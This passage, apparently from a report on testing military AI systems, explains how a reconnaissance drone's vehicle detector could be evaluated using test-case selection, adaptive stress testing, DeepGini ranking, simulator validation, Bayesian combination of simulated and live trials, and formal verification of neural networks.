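In simulation, where failures may be much rarer, selecting test cases can reduce the number of runs far more. Suppose a system fails only in one condition, which occurs once in 10,000 runs, and fails there one time in 100. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. To estimate that rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value, testers would need about 100 million random runs. If they know how common the condition is and simulate only that condition, they need about 10,000.

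The testers may have picked the wrong condition. If the system also fails once in 100,000 runs for an unrelated reason, the short test will never show it. The estimate will then be eleven times too low, because weighting cannot correct for cases that the testers never choose.

Choosing some cases very rarely is nearly as bad. Suppose the drone's testers mark 392 doubtful pictures and only eight of the others. About 92 percent of the time, they will find no miss among the eight and estimate a miss rate of around 2 percent, which is too low. If they do find one, it will have a weight of 45 and push the estimate above 13 percent, which is too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many tests, but a programme that runs the test once will get one of these wrong figures.

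Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) saw this happen in practice in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*. They tested methods developed mainly for image networks on 17 language models that classify code to detect duplication, security weaknesses or signs of poor maintenance. They gave each method 200 labels to estimate a model's accuracy, then compared the method's typical error over 30 runs with that of simple random sampling.

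One method chose inputs with probability proportional to their DeepGini score, a measure of the network's uncertainty, and divided each failure by its input's probability of selection. On duplicated code, its accuracy estimates were typically off by 34.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for random sampling. Keeping the selection rule but using an estimator that divides by the sum of the inverse-probability weights cut the error to 6.3 points, still worse than random sampling.

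A safer design also used DeepGini but formed groups that spread across the whole range of scores, then sampled randomly within each group. Its error was 0.021. This method and a close relative were the only ones that reliably did better than random sampling across the study, though the gain was often modest. On security weaknesses, for example, this method's error ranged from 0.028 to 0.033, depending on the score it used, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. Since error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the method needs about 6 to 32 percent fewer labels to match random sampling's error.

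Earlier results on image networks were more promising. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) used a network's learned internal representations to choose small samples. In experiments on three well-known families of image networks, this method needed only about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST, which uses results as they come in to choose further test cases, so that it finds errors while still estimating accuracy. When Asgari and colleagues tried DeepEST on code, its accuracy estimates were worse than random sampling's on all three tasks.

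These results are a good reason for the drone's programme to check that the proposed method would save half its marking before relying on it. They do not show that the method would fail, because the code tasks differ from aerial pictures. The programme could take an older set of fully marked pictures, hide most of the marks, and see whether the method comes closer to the known answer than random samples of the same size. *DeepSample* (2024) offers a family of methods to try, which differ in how they sample, what information they use to divide the inputs, and how they calculate the estimate.

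### Searching a simulator for likely failures

Choosing a good sampling distribution requires some idea of where a system fails. Adaptive stress testing automates the search for failures by using a learning program as an adversary in a simulator. The program searches for the most probable way to make the system fail.

At every step of a simulated run, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) sets out how it scores the run:

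- each disturbance earns the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely events cost more;
- a run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus;
- a run that ends safely incurs a penalty equal to how far it was from failure.

If the bonus is large enough, the adversary first learns to cause a failure and then learns to cause more likely ones. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure scores highest. The distance penalty helps the adversary learn because it is smaller for a near miss than for a run that was never dangerous.

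The method does not need access to the system's workings. If the simulator does not expose its internal state, the adversary chooses the seeds for the random-number generator instead. The same seeds always produce the same run, so engineers can replay any failure the adversary finds.

The paper applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. It counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, defined as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The search started from 100 two-aircraft encounters, drawn from a statistical model based on US radar data and chosen because they were likely to become dangerous. It ran each encounter 2,000 times and found a failure in 18 of the 100. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per encounter, it found failures in 25 of 100.

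The most useful discovery was a failure involving three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and ended up with instructions for the same rate of climb, so they closed on each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search can find real design faults. Many of the other failures depended on behaviour that is very rare among pilots, such as initially manoeuvring sharply against the system's instruction.

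The 18 percent is the share of deliberately risky starts from which the search found a failure, not the system's failure rate. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because there may be no failure to reach from that start or the adversary may have missed it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a later review, notes that neither stress testing nor random simulation guarantees a system's performance, because they may not try every scenario. The review also reports that engineers have since used the method on flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models.

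For the drone, the adversary could control the light, the trees and where each truck parks, and receive its bonus when the detector misses a whole column. Its findings would be only as good as the simulator, but the programme could still use them to choose which scenes to stage on the range and where to concentrate importance sampling.

The paper also compared two systems by running them side by side and rewarding failures in only one. From 2,700 starting encounters, it kept 27,000 runs. In 28 of these, there was a near collision with ACAS X but not with the older system it was designed to replace. Reversing the roles produced 39 runs with a near collision only under the older system. A programme could run its old and new detectors the same way to look for scenes that only the new one gets wrong.

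### Ranking pictures before anyone marks them

A reconnaissance unit can record thousands of hours of video, and labelling it may cost more than collecting it. In test prioritisation, testers run the network on all the unlabelled images and rank them by how likely the network is to be wrong about each one. People then label images from the top of the list until their budget runs out.

DeepGini is a popular way to rank test cases. It squares the probability that a classifier gives each possible answer, adds the squares, and subtracts the total from 1. If the classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.98 for a truck, 0.01 for a tank and 0.01 for a car, the score is about 0.04. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.62, and the picture ranks higher.

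Weiss and Tonella repeated the original evaluation of DeepGini on a larger scale in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022). They compared 39 ranking methods on three image tasks and one text task, using 32,200 trained models. They scored each ranking by how early the failures appeared. Random order scores about 50 percent, and a method that puts a few failures at the very top scores close to 100.

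| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | About 50% |
| DeepGini | 68.9% to 98.2% |
| 1 minus the highest probability | 68.8% to 98.2% |
| Neuron coverage | Mostly close to 50%, sometimes far below |

DeepGini was clearly useful, but ranking by the network's highest probability worked almost as well. The average failure was 31 percent of the way down DeepGini's list in the worst case and about 2 percent in the best, on clean images of handwritten digits. In a random order, it would be halfway down. The neuron coverage methods also took longer to calculate, so they are a poor choice for ranking.

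Weiss and Tonella also found that the original evaluation overstated DeepGini's performance. It used adversarial pictures, for which the wrong answer typically scores only slightly above the alternatives, so the network's confidence is low and DeepGini picks them out easily. With more realistic corruption, such as blur and noise, DeepGini's score on handwritten digits dropped from over 98 percent to about 88 percent. Anyone selling a ranking method to a defence programme should therefore show results on pictures from real sensors.

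More recent work supports the idea with some qualifications. Asgari and colleagues found that uncertainty scores also helped find failures early in models that classify code, but performance varied widely between tasks and models. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) introduced a method that generally found more faults than competing methods for the same number of labels. The evidence for this advantage comes from tests by the method's developers, and the share of faults among the chosen inputs fell as the number of labels grew.

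Given that decline, *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to stop marking. Marking stops when the estimated chance that the next label will reveal a fault falls below *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of a label and *v* is the value of finding a fault. If marking a picture costs £1 and finding a fault is worth £20, marking stops once that chance falls below one in 20. In the paper's experiments, this found 65 to 84 percent of the faults with 9 to 31 percent of the labels. With the same number of labels, random selection would find only 9 to 31 percent of the faults on average.

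This is a large saving for a team that wants to improve a detector, but it leaves between 16 and 35 percent of the known faults undiscovered, probably including those where the network was most confident. If the detector labels a hay baler as a truck with 99 percent confidence, the picture goes to the bottom of the list. The team may then stop marking because the remaining pictures look safe, even though the ranking does not reveal confident errors like this one.

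DeepGini may also fail to flag missed vehicles. It works only for classifiers, and a detector that overlooks a truck under a net may draw no box, which leaves no probabilities to rank. Testers could look for weak candidate boxes that the detector discarded, but there may be none if the camouflage is good. They can instead compare the detector's output with another source, such as the logged positions of vehicles on a range.

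A programme with a fixed budget can split its labels between top-ranked and randomly chosen pictures. With 600 labels, it could take 300 pictures from the top of the ranking and choose 300 at random from independent, representative sightings. If the detector misses none of the random 300, the programme can claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 percent. The ranked 300 do not support that claim, but they give the developers far more failures to work on.

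## Replacing field trials with simulation and cheaper prototypes

Choosing test cases carefully reduces how many a programme needs, but each live case still needs a test range, a crew and vehicles for the drone to find. Programmes can save more by running most cases in a simulator or on a cheaper prototype. The results come from the substitute, so the programme has to show how far they apply to the system it will field.

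### Building a simulator and checking it against live data

Testers first write down what the simulator is for, because it may be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) does this for a digital twin of British airspace, a simulator built from records of real flights. The twin could help plan routes or create training exercises, but its assurance case covers only what-if predictions of aircraft paths, for training and testing AI agents. The framework also has separate checks that the incoming data match the real world and that flights replayed in the twin match the data, which helps engineers find where an error began.

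For the drone, the stated purpose might be to estimate the detector's hit rate in daylight over roads and farmland. The team models the terrain, the vehicles, the sunlight and the camera's blur and noise, then runs the aircraft's detector software on the simulated images. Next, the team flies the real drone over a range where it knows every vehicle's position, and recreates each flight in the simulator with the same vehicles, height and sun angle. The team must use new flights for this comparison, because close agreement between simulated and real results proves little if the same flights were used to adjust the simulator.

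Suppose the programme decides in advance to trust the simulator wherever its hit rate is within four percentage points of the hit rate in live trials, after allowing for chance.

| Condition | Simulated hit rate | Live hit rate, with 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, noon | 97% | 96% of 400 (93.6 to 97.5%) | Trust the simulator here |
| Beside trees, noon | 94% | 86% of 200 (80.5 to 90.1%) | Improve the modelled trees and compare again |
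| Open road, low sun | 91% | No live flights | No basis for trust yet |

The team can now run most of its open-road cases at noon in the simulator. It still needs some live flights in those conditions, because a change to the camera, the detector or the simulator can make simulated and live results diverge. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to its annual report also calls for validating simulations with live data, and proposes collecting that data from exercises and operations as well as tests.

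Programmes sometimes treat finding no statistically significant difference as agreement, which makes them more likely to pass if they collect little live data. Suppose the simulated hit rate is 95 percent, the true live rate is 90 percent, and the team compares only 50 live sightings. At the usual 5 percent significance level, it has about a 38 percent chance of detecting the gap. A margin fixed in advance, like the four points above, avoids this because a small live sample gives an interval too wide to fit within the margin.

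### Combining simulated and live results

The numbers of tests calculated earlier limit the chance that a bad system passes. Bayesian methods instead give the probability that the system is good enough, but they need a starting assumption, called the prior, which the test results then update.

*Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* (Freeman and Wach, 2023) describes a standard Bayesian method for estimating a target detection rate. The prior is a beta distribution, a curve over all possible detection rates. Its parameters, *α* and *β*, act like counts of earlier successes and failures. After *s* new successes and *f* new failures, the parameters become *α* + *s* and *β* + *f*.

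Suppose a programme wants a 95 percent probability that its detector finds more than 90 percent of vehicles. It starts with *α* = *β* = 1, which treats every detection rate as equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, the probability that the rate exceeds 90 percent is

1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹.

This first passes 95 percent at *n* = 28, so the programme needs 28 successes in 28 live trials.

If the detector has already succeeded in 20 simulated trials, and the programme counts each as equal to a live one, eight live successes are enough. But if the simulator bears no relation to reality, only the eight live trials count, and they give a probability of just 61 percent. The programme can reduce this risk by counting each simulated success as a fraction of a live one.

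| Value of each simulated success | Live successes needed | Probability supported if the simulator is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 23 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 94% |
| 0 | 28 | 95% |

Discounting each run is not enough by itself, because a simulator can produce thousands of runs overnight. A thousand simulated successes at a value of 0.1 count as 100 live ones, and the programme would need no live trials at all. Those runs all share the simulator's errors, so the programme should also cap what they are worth together. If the simulated detection rate is *μ*, and simulated rates typically differ from live ones by *τ* (a standard deviation), a beta distribution with that mean and spread has a total weight of

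*μ*(1 − *μ*)/*τ*² − 1

live trials, however long the simulator runs. For a simulated rate of 95 percent and a typical error of five percentage points, the cap is 18 live trials. With a typical error of two points it is about 118, and with one point about 474. Halving the simulator's error is therefore worth far more than running it for another week. The typical error has to come from live comparisons like those in the first table, so a team that has compared only two conditions barely knows it. The formula also assumes that the errors go both ways. A simulator that always flatters the detector needs correcting first.

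Statisticians can also let the data help set the discount on simulated trials. One technique listed by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, the normalised power prior, treats the weight of a simulated trial relative to a live one as unknown and revises it according to how well simulated and live results agree. In the example, suppose every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, so the average is 0.50. Eight successes in eight live trials raise the average only to 0.58. Seven successes and one miss leave it at 0.50, and four misses lower it to 0.21. A handful of live trials can therefore expose a very poor simulator, but is too few to show that a simulator is good.

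### Cheaper prototypes

Multi-fidelity testing uses a series of substitutes, from cheap and crude to expensive and realistic. Freeman and Wach's team tried it in two small scenarios with YOLOv3, an older network in the same family as Air Sight's detection network. In the first, they used YOLOv3 to identify and track the players of two football teams in stock video, and blurred a copy of the video to simulate a worse camera. In the second, they used it to look for vehicles in video from a cheap Ryze Tello drone and a better Parrot ANAFI, with large vehicles representing the enemy.

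Freeman and Wach propose connecting such tests with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links the probabilities of results at each level. For a detector, the simplest link needs two figures: how often the fielded drone finds a vehicle that the cheap drone found, and how often it finds one that the cheap drone missed.

Suppose crews fly both drones over the same 100 vehicles. The cheap drone finds 92. The fielded drone finds 90 of those 92, and five of the other eight. The crews then fly only the cheap drone over 1,000 vehicles in harder conditions, and it finds 88 percent. The fielded drone's estimated rate is

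0.88 × 90/92 + 0.12 × 5/8 = 93.6%.

The second figure in that link comes from only eight vehicles. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 24 to 91 percent, and that uncertainty alone means the answer could lie anywhere from 89 to 97 percent. Flying the cheap drone over another 10,000 vehicles would not reduce this uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that the link stays the same in the harder conditions, but a better camera might help most there.

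Another standard method, the control variate, does not require testers to trust the substitute. They draw representative scenarios at random, fly some of them live, and recreate those in the simulator. Suppose the detector finds 94 of 100 vehicles live and 96 of the same 100 in simulation. It then finds 93 percent of vehicles in 10,000 simulated scenarios, which suggests that the original 100 were slightly easier than average. The testers therefore subtract up to three points from the live result, and they subtract more when simulated misses match live ones more closely.

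If all four vehicles missed in simulation are among the six missed live, the correlation is about 0.81. The estimate falls to about 91 percent and is as precise as one from roughly 290 live sightings. If only one of the four was also missed live, the correlation is 0.16. The estimate stays near 93 percent, and the simulator adds the equivalent of only about three sightings. A poor simulator therefore saves almost no live testing, but it does little harm to the estimate. Both cases have the same totals, so testers need to compare results vehicle by vehicle to tell them apart.

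### Whether access to the design reduces testing

Freeman and Wach hypothesise that testers need fewer samples if the government buys rights to the model itself along with the system, fewer again if it also buys rights to the learning algorithm and training data, and fewest if it adds the engineering models of the whole system. A programme could then weigh the price of those rights against the price of the tests they would save.

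The idea is plausible for finding faults. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from partly the same team, includes a heat map showing that most of one detector's errors were near the edges of the picture. A government tester with that map would know where to place vehicles. But access could also increase the testing needed, for instance by revealing that the developers had no winter pictures.

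Neither paper reports a measured saving. Freeman and Wach call their work "building blocks" for a later study of costs and benefits. That study would vary what testers know and find the least testing that is adequate in each case. They suggest Silverfish, a hypothetical system of networked ground munitions, as the test bed. Seif and colleagues mainly list what the approach still requires, including records of how realistic each test was and methods for relating one level to the next.

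Later public work has not filled the gap. In September 2023 the Acquisition Innovation Research Center planned case studies on real defence programmes for the following year. SERC (2024), a related systems engineering research centre, still writes in its slides that Bayesian techniques "can" carry data forward from early prototypes. A convincing test would give several teams different levels of access to the same detector and count how many samples each needed to reach the right verdict.

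### The F-35 and Aegis simulators

In the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment, pilots in linked cockpits fly a software model of the aircraft against simulated enemy forces. According to DOT&E, validation meant comparing the performance of simulated components, and of the whole simulated aircraft, with flight-test data. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) developed tools for these comparisons, including tools for comparing how the aircraft merges data from its sensors.

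In September 2023 testers completed 64 scored trials in the simulator. Eleven involved defending against enemy aircraft, 22 involved cruise missiles, and 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the trials included modern threats that open-air ranges cannot provide. Officials had accredited the simulator "with limitations", and it had 65 known deficiencies when the trials began, some in its models of the F-35 and of enemy systems. DOT&E reviewed the measures taken to compensate for the deficiencies and judged that the testing would be adequate.

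Testers had already finished the open-air part of the programme in 2021, so the 64 trials do not show how many flights a simulator can replace. The US Air Force Test Center's *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation* calls the simulator a "supplement to open-air testing". In a short promotional video, Minyon (2025), *The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE)*, the F-35 programme office calls it cost-effective, but the video's description gives no figure. DOT&E's final test report, issued in February 2024, is classified, so outsiders cannot judge the results either.

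Keeping the simulator up to date has also been slow. Engineers began integrating a model of the next aircraft software in August 2024. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* projected that the model's validation would last through fiscal 2026, with accreditation in fiscal 2027, more than two years after the work began. DOT&E also called the limited contracting for later models "unacceptable". A detector updated every month would need a simulator that can run each new version directly, without anyone rebuilding it as a model first.

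The Navy's Aegis missile-defence programme replaced some live tests with simulation. Fiore, the programme's former chief engineer, recalls the work, done from about 2007 to 2014, in *Quantifying Return on Investment in Digital Technical Data Packages for Combat Systems* (Fiore and Miller, 2026). Operational testers first asked for 12 live-fire flights. The team flew six "anchor tests", chosen to span the extremes of radar performance, target motion, environment and weapon timing, and used them to calibrate and validate a simulation. Once the Navy's testers and DOT&E had accepted the simulation, the team could run thousands of simulated engagements and reuse it after software changes.

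Fiore and Miller put the saving at about $222 million, which matches the estimated cost of six flights at about $37 million each, without subtracting the cost of building the simulation. Fiore now works for a company that supports a military digital-twin project. Nobody knows what the six cancelled tests would have shown. Aegis is also a poor guide to learned components, because missiles and radar waves follow equations that a few well-chosen flights can calibrate, while no comparable equations predict how the detector will respond to a truck half hidden by leaves.

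### Project Zeus and generated radar clutter

Britain's Ministry of Defence tried combining live and simulated tests of uncrewed systems in October 2023. Ten small and medium-sized companies spent three days at Radnor Range in Wales demonstrating a layered simulation of the site, connected to existing models of the systems under test. The simulation could represent weather, terrain and effects on satellite navigation. The government's account, *Project Zeus*, reports that the companies quickly linked their models to the ministry's simulation software and increased the range of some radar and radio sensors during the work.

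The demonstration showed that the pieces could work together. *Project Zeus* calls the approach "fast and effective" and expects it to help new technology reach users sooner, but it doesn't report test times, how many live trials were saved or how closely simulated and live results agreed. The longer sensor ranges are improvements to the equipment and do not show that the tests became more accurate.

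Simulation is particularly useful to radar developers because measured data are scarce and often restricted. *RASPNet* (2024) is a public collection of simulated radar clutter, the unwanted echo from ground, buildings and other objects. It was made with a simulator called RFView and covers 100 American landscapes, with 10,000 sets of clutter for each. Testing a network on these million sets will not reveal failures over kinds of terrain missing from the 100 landscapes.

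Guerci, Gogineni and colleagues used RFView to test deep-learning networks that locate moving ground targets in *A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems*. A 2025 blog post of the same title summarises the results. The team simulated an airborne radar off southern California and produced 5,000 maps of echoes by distance and speed. The best network, YOLOv7, had average errors on these maps of 0.15 in distance and 0.38 in the speed measurement, apparently in map cells, and its false-alarm and miss rates rounded to zero.

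The team then made the clutter four times as strong, an increase of 6 decibels. Performance fell sharply, so the designers enlarged the simulated antenna from 10 by 5 elements to 20 by 10. This is a good use of a simulator because they found a weakness and tried a remedy before anyone built the hardware.

In the last stage, a generative network produced artificial clutter in under 4 milliseconds per map, compared with 900 milliseconds for RFView. At those speeds, 5,000 maps take 20 seconds instead of 75 minutes, and a million take about an hour instead of ten days. This saves computing time, but the blog post mentions no live radar trial that would show whether it also leads to fewer flights.

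The paper also proposes using generated clutter to discover "Black Swan" events, rare failures that nobody thought to test. It reports how realistic the clutter looked and how fast it was generated, but no such failure that was then confirmed with a real radar. If the generator was trained on RFView's output, as the comparison suggests, it also reproduces RFView's errors.

### How the gap shows, and what simulation cannot reveal

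A gap between simulation and reality usually shows up as a lower score in the field. The National Academies committee warned that tests in controlled environments give over-optimistic evaluations of AI. Simulation can also understate performance. A detector trained on photographs may miss simulated trucks because their surfaces look artificial, and developers who retrain it on those misses are correcting for a flaw in the simulator. A program that searches a simulator for failures can also waste effort on ones that would not occur in reality, so testers should reproduce important failures in live tests.

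Testers can locate the gap by replacing one simulated part at a time. *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, written by Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs in 2019 for QinetiQ, a British defence company, sets out such a progression. Testers first simulate everything, then repeat the same cases with live data from other aircraft. Next, they fly the autonomous system while the aircraft working with it remain simulated. Finally, they fly them all, at first in separate airspace. If the drone's hit rate falls when real video replaces simulated video, the team should suspect the modelled scenery or camera. If it falls only in flight, they should suspect vibration, the onboard processor or the radio link.

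Some gaps between simulation and reality come from missing facts about the equipment. The chip maker NVIDIA compared its simulated car radar with a physical one, using metal reflectors at 1,211 positions, and found that the two largely agreed. It attributed minor discrepancies partly to incomplete product specifications and to having to estimate the signal level at which the real radar registers a detection. A defence programme that buys a sealed camera or radar may face the same problem. The test used simple metal targets, so it is weak evidence that the simulation would be accurate for a truck under a camouflage net.

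A simulator cannot reveal a fault whose cause nobody modelled. Besides nets that the enemy has not yet made, the drone's simulator might omit dust on the lens, a loose connector or an operator who has started to ignore the boxes. Simulated tests also miss some errors that the simulator helped to create. If the developers trained the detector on pictures from the same simulator, the detector may have learned a quirk of the simulated trucks, which will keep helping it score well in simulated tests.

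In a separate study, the Defense Science Board (2024) found that digital engineering had significant benefits in many programmes but was no substitute for real-world testing of complex phenomena. A programme that cuts its live flights should therefore use some of the remaining ones to test conditions that its simulator does not handle well. For the drone, that means flying with ordinary operators and a working radio link, against an opposing force that is allowed to hide its trucks however it likes.

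## Using mathematical proof and runtime safeguards to reduce testing

Test flights and simulated runs show how a system behaves only in the cases tried. A mathematical proof can cover every case in a stated region, and a runtime safeguard can limit the harm from faults the tests missed. Each can replace some tests, but neither does much to show whether the drone's detector recognises vehicles.

### How a tool proves a property of a network

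To verify a neural network formally, engineers specify a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in that region. A tool then calculates limits on the outputs across the region. If every output within those limits meets the condition, the tool has a proof. If it finds an input that breaks the condition, it returns that input as a counterexample. Otherwise it runs out of time and gives no answer.

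A tiny invented network can show the steps. It tells the drone how fast to climb after dropping below its minimum height. The input *x* measures how far the drone has dropped and *s* how fast it is sinking, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network calculates

*a* = max(0, *x* + *s*),

*b* = max(0, *x* − *s*),

climb = *a* − *b* + 0.5.

The property to prove is that the result is never negative for any *x* and *s* between 0 and 1, because a negative result would make the drone descend. Interval bounds track the lowest and highest possible values through each step.

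| Region | *a* | *b* | Climb | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All *x* and *s* | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | None yet |
| *x* from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 2 | Proved |
| *x* from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2.5 | Proved |

The calculation for the whole region is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest *a* with the highest *b*. These cannot occur together, since *a* is 0 only when *x* and *s* are both 0, and *b* is 1 only when *x* is 1. Splitting the region at *x* = 0.5 tightens the estimate enough to prove the property in both halves. The true minimum is 0.5. If the property had required a climb of at least 1, the tool could have tried *x* = *s* = 0 and returned it as a counterexample.

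Modern tools also bound and split, but their bounds are tighter because they track how each neuron depends on the inputs, not just its range. Many split on whether a neuron's total is positive or negative. Good bounds determine the sign for most neurons, so those need no split. In the worst case, each remaining neuron doubles the number of cases, so 300 of them would give 2³⁰⁰ cases.

### From days to seconds on ACAS Xu

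The standard benchmark is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Engineers trained 45 small networks to replace a lookup table that took up too much memory. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. It takes in five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores each of five turn advisories.

Katz and colleagues proposed ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One forbids the network to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property applies to ranges of distance, angle and speed, so one proof covers every encounter within them. Checking the properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

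An annual competition, VNN-COMP, makes progress since then easy to follow. Its organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), lists times for ACAS Xu. The three leading tools mostly needed one to five seconds for a proof, and 13 to 18 seconds for one of the hardest. When a counterexample existed, the winner, α,β-CROWN, usually found one in about a third of a second.

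The competition also includes much larger networks. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Results varied widely between types of network.

| Network | Size | Best tool's result | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million weights | 18 proofs in 18 problems | 20 minutes on average |
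| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million weights | 139 proofs and 39 counterexamples in 200 | 100 seconds |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | Images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 proofs in 72 | 5 minutes on average |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | No proofs and 36 counterexamples in 45 | 8 minutes |

Whether a proof succeeds depends less on the network's size than on the kind of network and the region of inputs the proof must cover. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only one pixel change. The traffic-sign networks store most of their weights as plus or minus one, and their problems allow larger changes. People chose these problems to challenge the tools, often after removing the easy ones, so the success rates do not predict how often a proof would succeed on a defence network.

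The tools can be wrong. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, did so 94 times. On a set of small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but the designers had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples, so the set is a poor check for false proofs. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a programme that plans to drop tests because of a proof should first confirm the result with a second, independently written tool.

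### Why a proof about pixels does not cover a new camouflage net

The ACAS Xu proofs are useful because five ranges of numbers can describe a dangerous encounter. Since nobody can describe "a truck under a net" as ranges of pixel values, image benchmarks usually check whether the answer for one picture stays the same when every pixel changes slightly.

These changes are tiny. For the vision transformers, each pixel value may change by one step on a scale of 255. In another benchmark, for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers in half a millionth of a second. Such proofs help against sensor noise and an attacker who can alter the picture slightly, but they don't cover a camouflage net, which changes hundreds of pixels by large amounts.

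Making the region bigger does not solve this. If a truck has a brightness of 110 and the field around it 70, a region that lets every pixel change by 40 includes a picture in which the truck cannot be told apart from the field. A good detector should draw no box there. The property "still finds the truck" is therefore false for any good detector, and more computing power would not make it provable.

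Training a network so that its properties can be proved also reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Permitted change per pixel | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct, and proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps in 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 steps in 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

A drone programme that needs to find 95 percent of vehicles could hardly accept such losses. Proofs for these and similar networks also take a lot of computing. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts, each limited to 1,000 seconds. Those timeouts used about 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

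The 66 percent is an average over test pictures, so estimating the equivalent figure for real missions would take as many representative pictures as estimating an ordinary hit rate. A proof extends each result to nearly identical pictures, but testers were never worried about leaving those out.

The property being proved may also leave out part of the specification. For the cut-down YOLO detector, the competition's property is that at least one box still identifies the object. A detector could satisfy this while covering the rest of the picture with false boxes, even though the drone's specification allows at most five an hour.

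A more promising approach is to describe the change to an image with a few numbers. One competition benchmark uses a second network to turn such numbers into slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verification tool tries to prove that the classifier identifies every version correctly. A programme could train a similar generator on images of known camouflage nets. The proof would cover every pattern the generator can produce, so its value would depend on how closely those patterns match real nets. An enemy could still use a pattern that the generator can't produce.

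### Combining proof with tests in a new environment

Mathematical proof can do more when a camera feeds a controller whose rules engineers know. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system by the error rates of its vision network, so engineers do not have to define the set of images a proof must cover.

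In a hypothetical example, the drone follows a road by camera. Engineers first compare the network's position estimates with the true positions. When the drone is a metre left of the centre line, the network places it on the line in 6 of 200 independent frames, which gives a 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 6.4 percent for that error rate. They calculate intervals in the same way for other positions and errors.

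A program called a model checker then combines the intervals with the steering rule and the drone's dynamics. It uses the least favourable rates the intervals allow to calculate the highest possible probability that the drone strays from the road.

Before using the drone somewhere new, such as over snow, testers collect data there and calculate the probability that the error rates still lie within the original intervals. Assuming that all values of an error rate were equally likely beforehand, 6 errors in 200 frames over snow would give a probability of about 95 percent for that one rate, and 12 errors would give about 52 percent.

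The final guarantee therefore combines two probabilities. For example, there might be a 90 percent probability that the drone stays near the road on at least 99 percent of flights over snow. An ordinary proof assumes that the new environment resembles the old one, whereas this method quantifies the uncertainty in that assumption.

Peper and colleagues tried it on a synthetic task of following waypoints and on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, judging its position from images. They report that the last step reliably separated familiar conditions from changed ones. Both tasks are much simpler than a military flight, and every new environment still needs its own test data. The method would save testing time because testers would not have to fly long enough to observe rare accidents. It does not suit the detector, because missing the column is already a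 failure, with no later steering rule to absorb the error.

### Language models and the code around the network

Much of the drone's other software is ordinary code that decodes video, reads radio messages and flies the aircraft home when the link fails. Engineers have long known how to prove properties of such code, and a supplement to DO-178C allows proofs to replace some tests. The obstacle was the amount of labour required. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

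Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large fall in the effort that formal verification requires. Researchers working with Theorem, a formal methods company, used the language model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

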